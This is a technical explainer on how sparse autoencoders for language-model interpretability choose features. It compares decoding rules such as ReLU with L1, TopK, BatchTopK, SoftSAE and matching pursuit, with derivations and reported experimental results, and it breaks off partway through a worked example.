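# Decoding methods for sparse autoencoders and the feature structure they produce

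## What does a sparse autoencoder do, and what is a decoding rule?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal vectors of a larger neural network. It approximates each vector as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large collection, which it learns from the same data. Most of its users work in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a network computes from its internal parts. They hope that each direction will correspond to something a person can name, such as French text or the mention of a dog. Any one vector can be approximated with many different sets of directions, some much better than others. The decoding rule is the procedure that selects the set.

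### Activations, features and superposition

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector with m entries for every token (a word or a piece of one). This vector is called an activation and is written x. In many layers, each entry is the output of one neuron. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that some neurons match a clean property of the input, such as a curve in an image, but that such neurons seem rare in large language models. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated properties, which makes it hard to find out what a layer represents by reading its neurons one by one.

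A feature is, roughly, a property of the input that the network represents. Elhage and colleagues tentatively define it more strictly as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and they concede that this is slightly circular. They also consider counting any function of the input, which would admit arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car", and counting only properties that humans understand, which would exclude a chemical structure that a protein-folding model had discovered before any chemist did. Because features are hard to define strictly, nobody has a list of a language model's true features against which to check a learned direction.

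The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that each feature has its own direction in the space of activations. If feature i has direction wᵢ and value fᵢ on some input, the activation is the sum f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … over all features. The values can be complicated, nonlinear functions of the text, but the activation has to be a linear function of the values. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". The architecture also supports the hypothesis, because a neuron in the next layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs and can therefore pick out a direction in one step.

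People use the name "linear representation hypothesis" for several different claims. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) calls it a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. The most useful distinction for decoding rules comes from *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), which separates the claim that a network represents features linearly from the claim that a linear map can read them back.

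*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which a nonlinear readout recovers much more than any linear one. A single number h stores two independent on/off features, with the first adding 1 and the second subtracting 1. A readout that uses a ReLU (the function that replaces negative numbers with zero) takes the positive part of h as the first feature and the positive part of −h as the second. It is wrong only when both features are on at once. If each is on 1% of the time, this readout recovers about 99% of the variance of each feature. The best linear readout recovers exactly half, however rare the features are.

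Storing two features in one dimension is an example of superposition, which means representing more features than there are dimensions. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and varied how often the features were active. When the features were nearly always active, the network kept the two most important ones on perpendicular axes and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Superposition causes interference, in which one active feature looks like slight activity in the features whose directions overlap with it. Rare features seldom interfere, so superposition does less harm as sparsity rises. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over from these toy networks to real ones.

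A space of m dimensions has room for only m mutually perpendicular directions, so under superposition some overlap is unavoidable. The standard measure of it is coherence. Çivril (2017), in *Sparse Approximation is Provably Hard under Coherent Dictionaries*, defines it for a matrix D with columns of length 1 as

μ(D) = max over i ≠ j of |⟨Dᵢ, Dⱼ⟩|,

the largest absolute inner product between two different columns. It is 0 when all columns are perpendicular and 1 when two of them lie on the same line. For the pentagon it is 0.81. High-dimensional spaces are much roomier, because the number of directions that can keep their overlaps below a fixed small value grows exponentially with m. A classical result, the Welch bound, says that p directions in m dimensions must have a coherence of at least √((p − m)/(m(p − 1))), which for 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions is only about 0.04. That is a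 floor, and a learned set of directions can lie far above it.

### The model and its two nested problems

A sparse autoencoder models an activation as

x ≈ Dz + b, with at most k nonzero entries in z.

D is the dictionary, a matrix with m rows and p columns. Each column is an atom, normally of length 1. The vector z is the code, which holds one coefficient per atom. Nearly all the coefficients are zero, and the number of nonzero ones is the code's L0. The bias b is a fixed offset. An atom and its coefficient together form a latent, a term that doesn't imply the unit matches a real feature. Usually p is several times m. For example, Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* describes splitting a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 units.

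*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) gives the conditions under which this model would be literally true. There must be many more atoms than dimensions, every pair of atoms must be nearly perpendicular, and each activation must use only a few atoms. The paper also collects findings that don't fit the model well, such as representations of the days of the week that need more than one dimension. Training doesn't reveal such mismatches, because an autoencoder returns some reconstruction whether or not the conditions hold.

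Fitting the model involves two problems, one inside the other. The inner problem, sparse approximation, is to find the code z that minimises the error ‖x − b − Dz‖ for a fixed dictionary D, using at most k atoms. Once the atoms are chosen, ordinary least squares gives their coefficients. Choosing the atoms is the hard part, because with 4,096 atoms and k = 10 there are about 3.6 × 10²⁹ possible sets.

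If the atoms were perpendicular, one could find the active ones without a search by taking the inner product of x − b with every atom and keeping the k largest in absolute value. When atoms overlap, each inner product also includes contributions from the others, so the largest ones may belong to atoms that had no part in producing x. Sometimes x doesn't contain enough information to identify the active atoms. Shi and colleagues give the example of three unit vectors in a plane at 120° to one another. If all three are active with equal strength, they sum to zero, and no rule can distinguish that activation from one with no active atoms.

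The inner problem is NP-hard in general, so no algorithm solves every instance in reasonable time unless P = NP, which few computer scientists expect. The known guarantees for efficient greedy methods require a coherence no larger than roughly 1/k. Çivril shows that if the coherence may be any fixed constant, however small, then for some k no efficient k-atom method can guarantee an error within any factor of the best possible, again unless P = NP. His proof relies on specially built dictionaries, so it gives little indication of how well a method will do on the activations of an actual language model. But if a rule does succeed there, its success must come from the particular dictionary and data.

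Candes and Tao (2004), in *Decoding by Linear Programming*, replace the count of nonzero coefficients with the sum of their absolute values (the L1 norm), which turns the search into a tractable convex problem. They prove that its solution is exactly the sparse vector sought, provided that every small group of atoms behaves almost like a perpendicular set. Under a condition of this kind, a solver that works on each input separately needs a number of dimensions roughly proportional to k, the number of features active together. According to Shi and colleagues, a single linear map that must handle every combination of k features needs a number nearly proportional to k². They add that before applying such a guarantee to a trained network, one has to check that the network meets its conditions.

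The outer problem is to learn the dictionary. Tillmann (2014), in *On the Computational Intractability of Exact and Approximate Dictionary Learning*, proves that finding the dictionary with the sparsest exact codes is NP-hard, even with only as many atoms as dimensions. He also notes that the problem becomes trivial if the dictionary can have one atom per training vector, because copying the data into the dictionary gives every vector a perfect reconstruction with an L0 of 1. Such a dictionary explains nothing. Real dictionaries have far fewer atoms than training vectors, but the example shows that sparsity and low error alone are not enough to show understanding.

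Classical sparse coding attacks the two problems in alternation. As O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, describe it, one step holds the dictionary fixed and solves for the code of each input, and the next holds the codes fixed and improves the dictionary. A standard sparse autoencoder drops the solving. It computes

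z = σ(Wᵀ(x − b) + c),

where W and c are learned weights and biases and σ is a nonlinear function, such as ReLU, that sets most entries to zero. Training adjusts W, c, D and b together to lower the squared reconstruction error, usually with a penalty or a hard limit on the number or size of the coefficients. A new activation then costs one matrix multiplication in place of a whole optimisation. The resulting loss in code quality has a name, the amortisation gap.

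### Encoder, decoder and decoding rule

In the autoencoder literature, the encoder maps an activation to a code z, and the decoder is the matrix D that maps the code back to an activation. In signal recovery, the terms are reversed. Candes and Tao consider a sender who multiplies a message by a coding matrix and a receiver who gets the result with a few corrupted entries. Decoding then means finding the sparse vector of errors, which is the same kind of task as finding z. Shi and colleagues apply this usage to neural networks. The network encodes feature values into an activation, and the part of the autoencoder that computes coefficients is a decoder because it tries to recover those values.

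| Step | Autoencoder literature | Signal recovery | Term used below |
|---|---|---|---|
| From activation to code | encoder, inference | decoder, decoding | decoding rule |
| From code to activation | decoder | encoder, coding matrix | dictionary |

A decoding rule is any procedure that produces a code for a given activation and dictionary. Examples include the formula above; TopK, which keeps the k largest scores; matching pursuit, which picks atoms one at a time; and an iterative solver that starts from scratch on every input.

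### How the rule shapes the dictionary

Every decoding rule reconstructs the activation with a linear sum of the same form, Dz + b, but the choice of rule affects how the atoms are trained. If r = x − b − Dz is the residual, the part of the activation that the sum misses, then gradient descent on the squared error moves atom i by an amount proportional to zᵢ r. An atom with a coefficient of zero therefore does not move on that input, and the others move in proportion to their coefficients.

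Suppose a dictionary in the plane has two atoms, (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), the bias is zero, the activation is (1, 0.4), and the decoding rule may use only one atom. If the rule selects the first atom with coefficient 1, the residual is (0, 0.4), and training tilts that atom upwards, towards the activation. If the rule selects the second atom with coefficient 1.04, the residual is roughly (0.17, −0.22), and training tilts the second atom downwards and leaves the first unchanged. Over millions of activations, each atom moves towards the direction that best reconstructs the inputs for which the rule selects it, so two rules can learn different dictionaries from the same data. Shi and colleagues point out that accurate reconstruction alone cannot determine which directions are the network's own.

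It also follows that training with a rule is a different experiment from switching to it afterwards. O'Neill and colleagues call the switch inference-time optimisation. It keeps the dictionary of a trained autoencoder, discards the encoder, and solves for the code of each input. This changes the codes but not the atoms, which were learned under the old rule.

### From image patches to language models

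The atoms already depended on the codes in the algorithm that started the field. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field tested whether sparseness alone could explain how cells in the primary visual cortex respond to small, oriented edges. They took patches of 16 × 16 pixels from ten photographs of natural scenes and learned 192 atoms, which they called basis functions. They solved for each patch's coefficients first, then used those coefficients to adjust the atoms after every 100 patches. After about 400,000 patches, most of the atoms had become localised, oriented edge detectors much like the cells. Olshausen and Field noted that the atoms may overlap and may outnumber the input dimensions, because the penalty on non-sparse codes selects among overlapping candidates. Their 1997 paper, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete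 basis set*, studied the case where atoms outnumber dimensions.

*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) traces sparse autoencoders to work by Coates and Ng in 2011 and by Makhzani and Frey in 2014, who trained on images and again found edges. Researchers began applying them to language models in the autumn of 2023. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reported dictionaries with more interpretable units than comparable methods produced, learned from unlabelled activations with orders of magnitude less computation than training the language models had needed. Weeks later, in *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) extracted many interpretable units from a one-layer version of the transformer, the type of network behind current language models. By 2024 a group at OpenAI had trained an autoencoder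 with 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4.

These autoencoders computed their codes in one pass, partly to save computation and partly because of an argument that Shi and colleagues recount. Bricken and colleagues made the argument, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues took it up in 2024 but did not test it. A network's layers apply a linear map followed by a simple nonlinearity, so if only an iterative solver can find a given code, the network may be unable to use the information in it. The code would then describe something that plays no part in the network's computation. *From Flat to Hierarchical* argues instead that a one-pass rule will miss some meaningful features because a single linear readout cannot recover them.

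## How do TopK and other one-pass rules choose features?

A one-pass rule computes z = σ(s), where s = Wᵀ(x − b) + c contains one score for each atom. The score sᵢ is the inner product of the centred activation x − b with column wᵢ of W, the direction used to detect feature i, plus a fixed offset cᵢ. In the simplest version W equals the dictionary D, so wᵢ is atom i itself. The common one-pass rules all compute scores this way and differ in σ, which determines from the scores alone which latents are active and what coefficient each active latent receives.

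### ReLU and shrinkage

The first sparse autoencoders for language models used ReLU. Any number of scores can be positive, so ReLU alone doesn't guarantee a sparse code. Training therefore adds a penalty of λ times the code's L1 norm to the squared error. A larger λ gives sparser codes. The atoms must have a fixed length, because otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty by halving every coefficient and doubling every atom.

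The penalty also makes the surviving coefficients too small, an effect known as shrinkage. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, derive its size for atoms that are perpendicular and have length 1. Suppose atom i has a true coefficient a ≥ 0. With perpendicular atoms, the squared error splits into one term per atom plus a constant, so the best zᵢ minimises

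(zᵢ − a)² + λ|zᵢ|.

For positive zᵢ the derivative is 2(zᵢ − a) + λ, which is zero at zᵢ = a − λ/2. If a is less than λ/2, that point is negative and the minimum lies at zero instead. The solution is therefore

zᵢ = max(a − λ/2, 0).

With λ = 0.4, a coefficient of 1 becomes 0.8, one of 0.3 becomes 0.1, and one of 0.15 becomes 0. Weak features lose the largest share of their strength. A ReLU rule computes this solution exactly when W = D and every cᵢ is −λ/2. The number λ/2 is then both the threshold that a score must pass and the amount subtracted from every score that passes.

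JumpReLU, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced in 2024, separates the two roles. It keeps sᵢ unchanged above a learned threshold θᵢ and returns zero otherwise, so with a threshold of 0.2 a score of 1 stays 1. The jump at the threshold makes training harder, because a tiny change in θᵢ usually changes no coefficient and so gives no gradient. Rajamanoharan and colleagues use an approximate gradient near the jump and penalise L0 directly. Gated autoencoders also avoid shrinkage, by using one computation to decide whether a latent is active and another to set its coefficient.

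### TopK

TopK removes the penalty. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI proposed it for language models in 2024, building on an earlier autoencoder by Makhzani and Frey. The rule keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero. Most implementations also apply ReLU, so a code has fewer than k active latents if fewer than k scores are positive. Ma and colleagues show that, in the perpendicular case, TopK returns the coefficient a unchanged if a is among the k largest in absolute value and sets it to zero otherwise.

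During training, a latent that never ranks among the top k gets no gradient from the reconstruction error, so it may stay permanently inactive. Researchers call such latents dead. Gao and colleagues address this with an auxiliary loss that trains long-inactive latents to reconstruct the residual.

Both L1 and TopK favour features concentrated in a single direction. Ma and colleagues model an activation as one stable component plus random variation spread evenly over n other perpendicular directions. In text where a language model reasons step by step, for example, the stable component could be a recurring word such as "wait", and the variation could be the many ways of phrasing the same reasoning. Under L1 with a fixed λ, the share of the variation that the code captures shrinks exponentially as n grows. Under TopK, the expected share is at most (k/n)(2 ln(2n) + 2), which is 17% for k = 10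 and n = 1,000. Their analysis assumes a perfect dictionary, so the sparsity constraint alone causes this loss of variation. A latent that seems to detect reasoning may therefore detect only the word that accompanies it. Ma and colleagues present the model as motivation for their experiments, not as a full account of how autoencoders train.

### L1 and TopK on data with known features

In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) compared the two rules on a toy network that compresses 32 known features into 8 dimensions. Each feature is zero on 95% of inputs and takes a random value between 0 and 1 on the rest. The network learned to represent the 22 most important features well and dropped the other 10. Bal then trained autoencoders with 128 atoms on the network's activations, using three random seeds per setting, and counted a represented feature as recovered if its direction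 had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with some atom.

| Rule | Setting | Mean L0 | Reconstruction error | Share of the 22 features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | λ = 0.1 | 4.4 | 0.0143 | 0.77 |
| L1 | λ = 0.03 | 7.9 | 0.0052 | 0.27 |
| L1 | λ = 0.003 | 14.7 | 0.0031 | 0.15 |
| TopK | k = 4 | 4.0 | 0.0106 | 1.00 |
| TopK | k = 6 | 6.0 | 0.0017 | 0.53 |
| TopK | k = 9 | 9.0 | 0.0006 | 0.23 |
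| TopK | k = 13 | 12.9 | 0.0003 | 0.11 |

At an L0 of about 4, TopK recovered every represented feature with every seed, while L1 recovered 77% and had a higher error. To test whether shrinkage contributed, Bal repeated an experiment by Gao and colleagues. For 5,000 new activations, Bal kept the atoms each autoencoder had selected and re-optimised only their coefficients. The L1 coefficients rose by 22.5% on average, and the error fell by 91.2%. The average TopK coefficient barely changed (−0.05%), so TopK had no systematic bias towards zero. Its error still fell by 64.8%, which means many individual coefficients were too high or too low for the atoms selected. A one-pass rule takes each coefficient from its own score, whereas the re-optimisation fitted them jointly.

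Within each rule, the settings that reconstruct best recover the fewest features. Much of this is because few features are active at once. Inputs average 1.6 active features, and 98% have four or fewer, so k = 4 is nearly always enough. At k = 13, k exceeds the 8 dimensions of the space. Any activation is an exact combination of 8 suitable atoms, whether or not those atoms match features, so low error no longer depends on finding the right directions. The surplus atoms also receive gradients on inputs where they match no active feature, and those gradients can pull them away from any feature.

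The size of the drop is uncertain. When Bal retrained the same two TopK configurations with a fully deterministic procedure, the SAE with k = 4 again recovered all 22 features, but the one with k = 13 recovered 18 (82%) under the same criterion. The original 11% is not a dependable estimate. The L1 results also fall as L0 rises, which supports the direction of the effect. The situation is also less extreme in language models, where k is typically far below the number of dimensions. Too high a k would still leave surplus latents to fill there, but it wouldn't make exact reconstruction trivial.

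A one-pass rule can also fail to use a direction that the autoencoder has recovered. In the retrained k = 4 autoencoder, two of the 22 features had a matching atom (cosine similarity above 0.999) that was never active when the feature was present. Each of these features lay almost exactly opposite another feature, and the autoencoder had learned a single atom for their shared axis. That atom was active on every input containing the other feature, but its score for the opposite one was negative, so ReLU set it to zero.

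Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* by allowing negative coefficients, so that one latent can cover both directions of an axis. On activations from two language models, at an L0 of 64, their autoencoder had half as many latents as an ordinary gated one. It explained almost as much variance or more, and its share of dead latents was 35 to 82 percentage points lower. But when they examined the two sides of individual latents without knowing which method had produced them, they rarely found nameable opposites. Signed coefficients evidently save capacity, but the two features sharing a latent may be unrelated.

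### Overlapping atoms and wrong scores

Overlap between atoms can put the wrong ones at the top of the ranking. To see how much overlap the method tolerates, suppose that W = D, that b and c are zero, and that x is an exact sum of k atoms with positive coefficients. The score of atom i is then

sᵢ = zᵢ + Σ ⟨Dᵢ, Dⱼ⟩ zⱼ, summed over all j ≠ i.

Shi and colleagues call the first term signal and the sum cross-talk. If the coherence of the dictionary is μ, each active atom changes the score of any other atom by at most μ times its own coefficient. Let z_min and z_max be the smallest and largest coefficients of the k active atoms. An active atom receives cross-talk from k − 1 others, so its score is at least z_min − (k − 1)μ z_max. An inactive atom receives it from all k, so its score is at most kμ z_max. TopK is certain to select the right atoms if the lowest possible active score exceeds the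 highest possible inactive one, which gives the condition

z_min / z_max > (2k − 1)μ.

This condition is hard to meet. Even if 4,096 atoms in 512 dimensions reached the Welch bound (μ = 0.041) and all active coefficients were equal, the guarantee would hold only up to k = 12. If the strongest coefficient were five times the weakest, it would hold only up to k = 2. Researchers routinely use much larger values of k.

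The condition is sufficient but not necessary. It assumes that every overlap is as large as possible and has the most harmful sign, but in practice most overlaps are smaller, and positive and negative contributions partly cancel. When the condition fails, TopK may still select correctly, depending on which atoms are active together. The greatest risk comes from an inactive atom that overlaps positively with several active ones, because their contributions can add up to a higher score than that of a weakly active atom.

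Most autoencoders learn W separately from D, which can reduce cross-talk. The cross-talk depends on the inner products ⟨wᵢ, Dⱼ⟩, and training can tilt wᵢ away from the atoms that most often interfere with feature i. With only two atoms in a plane, w₁ can be perpendicular to D₂, which removes D₂'s cross-talk into latent 1. The bias cᵢ can also cancel the average cross-talk that latent i receives.

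Separate weights can't remove all of it, however, because a nonzero wᵢ in m dimensions can be perpendicular to at most m − 1 independent directions, and a large dictionary has many more atoms than that. Shi and colleagues quantify the limit for scores used as coefficient estimates without a nonlinearity, assuming uncorrelated features with mean zero and equal variance. For an evenly spread dictionary of p atoms, the best separate weights reduce the total squared error by a factor of p/m compared with W = D. With 4,096 atoms in 512 dimensions, that factor is 8, and the remaining error equals seven eighths of the features' total variance. This figure is not an error rate for TopK, because a nonlinearity can discard many small false scores.

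The remaining difficulty is that W is the same for every input. The best direction for detecting feature i depends on which other features are active, since wᵢ should have little overlap with them. A one-pass rule has to use one compromise direction per feature for all combinations of active features.

### Letting the number of features vary

TopK also allows the same number of latents for every input. In Bal's toy network, about 19% of inputs have no active features. Yet the mean L0 at k = 4 was 4.00, so the autoencoder must have used all four latents on practically every input, including the empty ones. When more than k features are active, TopK leaves out at least one.

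BatchTopK, which Bussmann, Leask and Nanda introduced in 2024, sets the budget for a batch of inputs rather than for each input. In a batch of n inputs, it keeps the nk largest scores, so an input can use more or fewer than k latents. At test time, this would make an input's code depend on the other inputs in its batch, so the autoencoder instead uses a fixed threshold, which it estimates during training from a running average of activation statistics. BatchTopK then works like JumpReLU with one threshold for all latents.

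Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026), in *SoftSAE*, compared several of these rules on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google, using 16,384 latents. At k = 80, TopK and BatchTopK both explained 88.2% of the variance, but BatchTopK used only 75.6 latents on average. At k = 160, both explained 90.4% and BatchTopK used 150.6 latents, a similar reduction. On image embeddings from CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions, BatchTopK's threshold let through more latents than intended, averaging 152.8 per input when k was 140. They had trained the autoencoder on one image collection and evaluated it on another, which may account for the excess.

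Their main objection is that a high score doesn't always mean a separate feature. Several latents may score highly because they overlap with the same active feature, and a global threshold would admit them all. SoftSAE, their alternative, predicts a budget for each input before selecting any latents. A small network with one hidden layer reads the activation x and outputs

k̂ = k_max · sigmoid(network(x)),

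which lies between 0 and k_max. In their experiments k_max was twice the target average k.

Hard selection would give the budget network no useful gradient, so for most of training SoftSAE multiplies each score by a weight between 0 and 1, with the weights adding up to k̂. A penalty rises smoothly as the average k̂ approaches and exceeds k. The soft weights let the autoencoder hide information in latents with tiny but nonzero weights. To prevent this, Stępień and colleagues froze the budget network for the last 10,000 steps on Gemma and switched to ordinary TopK with k̂ rounded to a whole number. SoftSAE also uses this rule at test time.

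The predicted budgets roughly follow visible complexity. Images of a single object on a plain background received low budgets, while images with text or several objects received high ones. Covering part of an image with a black rectangle lowered the budget less than blurring that part or filling it in to match the background. Stępień and colleagues conclude that the network partly treats sharp artificial edges as content.

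SoftSAE did not improve reconstruction on Gemma. At k = 320 it explained 92.0% of the variance with 302 active latents, while BatchTopK explained 92.8% with the same number. Its advantage was lower absorption, which occurs when a latent for a general feature fails to activate because a more specific latent activates instead. The absorption score at k = 320 was 0.029, against 0.048 for TopK and 0.072 for BatchTopK. At k = 20, SoftSAE scored worse than TopK (0.299 against 0.255), so its advantage depended on a large k. At k = 40, Matryoshka training, which makes the first latents in the dictionary reconstruct the activation without the rest, reduced absorption to 0.056, compared with SoftSAE's 0.226. SoftSAE also took about 6 hours to train, compared with 2.5 for the other methods.

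Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, keep k fixed and change the scores that compete for it. In ordinary TopK training, the reconstruction error puts no pressure on scores that miss the cut. A latent may therefore fall just short on thousands of unrelated inputs and occasionally get through. Jacquier and colleagues tried two penalties on the scores, both applied after ReLU but before selection:

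- The off-support penalty is the sum of all scores that TopK does not select. It pushes a latent towards zero on inputs where the latent isn't needed and leaves the selected coefficients almost unchanged.
- The ratio penalty is the L1 norm of the scores divided by their L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares). It is lowest when a few scores are much larger than the rest. Multiplying all scores by the same number doesn't change it, so it gives no incentive for overall shrinkage.

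Both penalties apply only to latents that TopK selects for at least one input in the current batch. Without this restriction, the penalties would push unused latents towards zero, and nothing would counteract that push. In one configuration with 8,192 latents, removing the restriction raised the number of dead latents under the off-support penalty from 40 to 2,514.

Jacquier and colleagues tested the penalties on embeddings from three image models, with k set to 32, 64 or 128. Their main measure was a monosemanticity score, which is high when the images that activate a latent are similar to one another. For an image classifier at k = 32 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the off-support penalty raised the mean score from 0.346 to 0.474. The share of variance explained barely changed (0.780 against 0.776). The score rose from 0.498 to 0.526 for CLIP, and only from 0.586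 to 0.594 for a third model, SigLIP2. The ratio penalty usually gave smaller gains in monosemanticity and slightly better reconstruction. It also made the autoencoder less sensitive to a change of k after training. An ordinary L1 penalty that included the selected scores harmed reconstruction much more as its strength increased, as expected from the shrinkage formula.

The monosemanticity score measures similarity with the same image model whose embeddings the autoencoder decomposes, and Jacquier and colleagues chose the penalty strength that raised the score most on validation data. Both choices could make the result look better than it is. But a check against human labels also showed an improvement. For the classifier at k = 32, the off-support penalty raised the average share of a latent's activating images that belonged to their most common class from 24% to 38%. Reconstruction error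 hardly changed, so it alone would not have revealed the improvement.

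## How does matching pursuit choose features one at a time?

Matching pursuit selects one atom, subtracts its contribution from the activation, and recomputes all the scores on what is left. If another atom scored highly only because it overlaps with the selected one, its score drops before the next choice. SoftSAE and the penalties on TopK scores change how many latents are selected or how large the competing scores are, but every score still comes from a single multiplication with the whole activation.

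Mallat and Zhang devised matching pursuit in the early 1990s to express signals as sums of waveforms from a large dictionary. In *Adaptive time-frequency decompositions*, Davis, Mallat and Zhang (1994) explain that the algorithm chooses greedily because the exact problem is NP-hard. In 2025 a group centred on Harvard and EPFL built the algorithm into a sparse autoencoder called MP-SAE. The group describes it in two papers, *From Flat to Hierarchical* and the shorter *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025).

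### The algorithm

Given a dictionary D, a bias b and an activation x, MP-SAE computes a code as follows.

1. Set the residual to r₀ = x − b and every coefficient in z to zero.
2. At step t, compute the inner product of every atom with the current residual rₜ₋₁.
3. Select the atom Dⱼ with the largest inner product, and call that inner product aₜ.
4. Add aₜ to the coefficient zⱼ.
5. Subtract the atom's contribution, so that the new residual is rₜ = rₜ₋₁ − aₜDⱼ.
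6. Go back to line 2, unless a stopping rule applies.

The reconstruction is Dz + b, and the last residual is the part of the activation that it misses.

The first pass through line 2 computes the same scores as a TopK autoencoder that uses the atoms as encoder weights. In *Shaped SAEs*, Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) describe the scoring in their own one-pass autoencoder as the first step of matching pursuit, applied to all atoms at once without updating the residual.

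The second pass is where the two methods part. Suppose the first step selected D₁, and take the bias to be zero. The new score of any other atom Dᵢ is

⟨Dᵢ, r₁⟩ = ⟨Dᵢ, x⟩ − ⟨D₁, x⟩⟨Dᵢ, D₁⟩ = ⟨Dᵢ − ⟨Dᵢ, D₁⟩D₁, x⟩.

The vector on the left of the last inner product is Dᵢ with its overlap with D₁ removed. The direction used to detect feature i therefore depends on whether D₁ is already in the code, whereas a one-pass rule has to use the same direction in both cases. Each step of matching pursuit is linear in the residual, but the residual depends on earlier selections, so the finished code is a nonlinear function of x and can include features that a single linear readout would miss.

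### What each subtraction guarantees

Two properties follow directly from line 5, provided that the selected atom has length 1. First, the new residual is orthogonal to the atom just selected:

⟨Dⱼ, rₜ⟩ = ⟨Dⱼ, rₜ₋₁⟩ − aₜ⟨Dⱼ, Dⱼ⟩ = aₜ − aₜ = 0.

Second, the squared length of the residual falls by exactly aₜ². Since rₜ₋₁ = rₜ + aₜDⱼ and the two parts are perpendicular, Pythagoras's theorem gives

‖rₜ₋₁‖² = ‖rₜ‖² + aₜ².

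So the atom whose inner product with the residual is largest in absolute value reduces the error most in the current step. Both proofs hold however line 3 picks the atom, as long as the coefficient is that atom's inner product with the residual.

If the atom has length ℓ instead of 1, the same algebra gives it an inner product of aₜ(1 − ℓ²) with the new residual, and the residual's squared length falls by aₜ²(2 − ℓ²). An atom of length 0.9 therefore keeps 19% of its inner product with the residual. The error falls if the atom is shorter than √2 and grows if it is longer. In its image experiments, *From Flat to Hierarchical* limits atoms to a length of at most 1 but doesn't fix them at 1, and they can become shorter during training. Subtracting one of these shorter atoms still always reduces the error, but the new residual is only approximately orthogonal to the atom.

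The orthogonality is also guaranteed only for the latest atom. If the algorithm selects D₁ and then D₂, the residual after the second step has an inner product of −a₂⟨D₁, D₂⟩ with D₁, which is zero only if the two atoms are orthogonal or a₂ is zero. *From Flat to Hierarchical* reports that in trained autoencoders the residual is often nearly orthogonal to all the earlier selections. The algorithm doesn't enforce this, so it must come from the dictionary that training produces. The paper uses this near-orthogonality as part of its argument that MP-SAE suits conditional orthogonality, in which atoms at different levels of a hierarchy are orthogonal.

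### An example where it finds the right atoms

Take three atoms in three dimensions, with no bias:

D₁ = (1, 0, 0), D₂ = (0.8, 0.6, 0), D₃ = (0, 0, 1).

Let the activation be x = (2, 0, 1), which equals 2D₁ + D₃. With k = 2, the correct features are D₁ and D₃.

The inner products of x with the three atoms are 2, 1.6 and 1. TopK with tied weights keeps the two largest, so it selects D₁ and D₂. D₂ was not used to produce x, but it overlaps with D₁ and so receives 80% of D₁'s coefficient. The reconstruction is 2D₁ + 1.6D₂ = (3.28, 0.96, 0), with a squared error of 3.56. Refitting the two coefficients by least squares would lower the error only to 1, because neither atom extends into the third dimension.

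Matching pursuit starts with the same scores and also selects D₁ first.

| Step | Score of D₁ | Score of D₂ | Score of D₃ | Selection | Residual afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.6 | 1 | D₁, coefficient 2 | (0, 0, 1) |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | D₃, coefficient 1 | (0, 0, 0) |

The first subtraction lowers the score of D₂ from 1.6 to 0, and the second step selects D₃. The squared length of the residual falls from 5 to 1 after the first step and to 0 after the second, so the reconstruction is exact.

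The comparison is somewhat unfair to TopK, because most TopK autoencoders learn their encoder weights separately. These three atoms are linearly independent, so separate weights can remove the cross-talk completely: w₁ = (1, −4/3, 0), w₂ = (0, 5/3, 0) and w₃ = (0, 0, 1). These weights give x scores of 2, 0 and 1, which is the correct code. Separate weights can't remove all the cross-talk when a dictionary has more atoms than dimensions.

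### When the selection is certain to be right

*Gradient Pursuits* (Blumensath and Davies, 2008) restates a theorem about when greedy selection works. Suppose x is an exact combination of a certain set of atoms, called the active set. For each atom outside the set, we find the combination of active atoms that best approximates it and add up the absolute values of the coefficients. If this sum is at most 1 for every outside atom, matching pursuit picks from the active set at every step, although an outside atom may tie when the sum is exactly 1. If the sum exceeds 1 for any outside atom, matching pursuit may pick an atom outside the set.

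In the example, the active set is D₁ and D₃. The closest approximation to D₂ from these two is 0.8D₁ + 0D₃. Its coefficients sum to 0.8, so the theorem applies.

The test covers only the atoms and doesn't ask how strongly each feature is active. TopK has a stricter requirement. The guarantee for it in the previous section was z_min/z_max > (2k − 1)μ. For matching pursuit, the total in the theorem can never exceed kμ/(1 − (k − 1)μ) when the denominator is positive, and this is at most 1 if

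1 ≥ (2k − 1)μ.

The condition for matching pursuit is nearly the same as the one for TopK, except that it doesn't depend on the ratio of the coefficients. In the previous section's example, a fivefold difference in strength lowered the guarantee for TopK from k = 12 to k = 2. The guarantee for matching pursuit stays at k = 12, because subtracting a strong feature stops its cross-talk from hiding the weak ones.

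Even when the guarantee holds and matching pursuit selects only correct atoms, it may not find all k of them in k steps, because it can select the same atom more than once.

### An example where the first choice is wrong

Now take the atoms

D₁ = (1, 0, 0), D₂ = (0, 1, 0), D₃ = (0.7, 0.7, 0.141),

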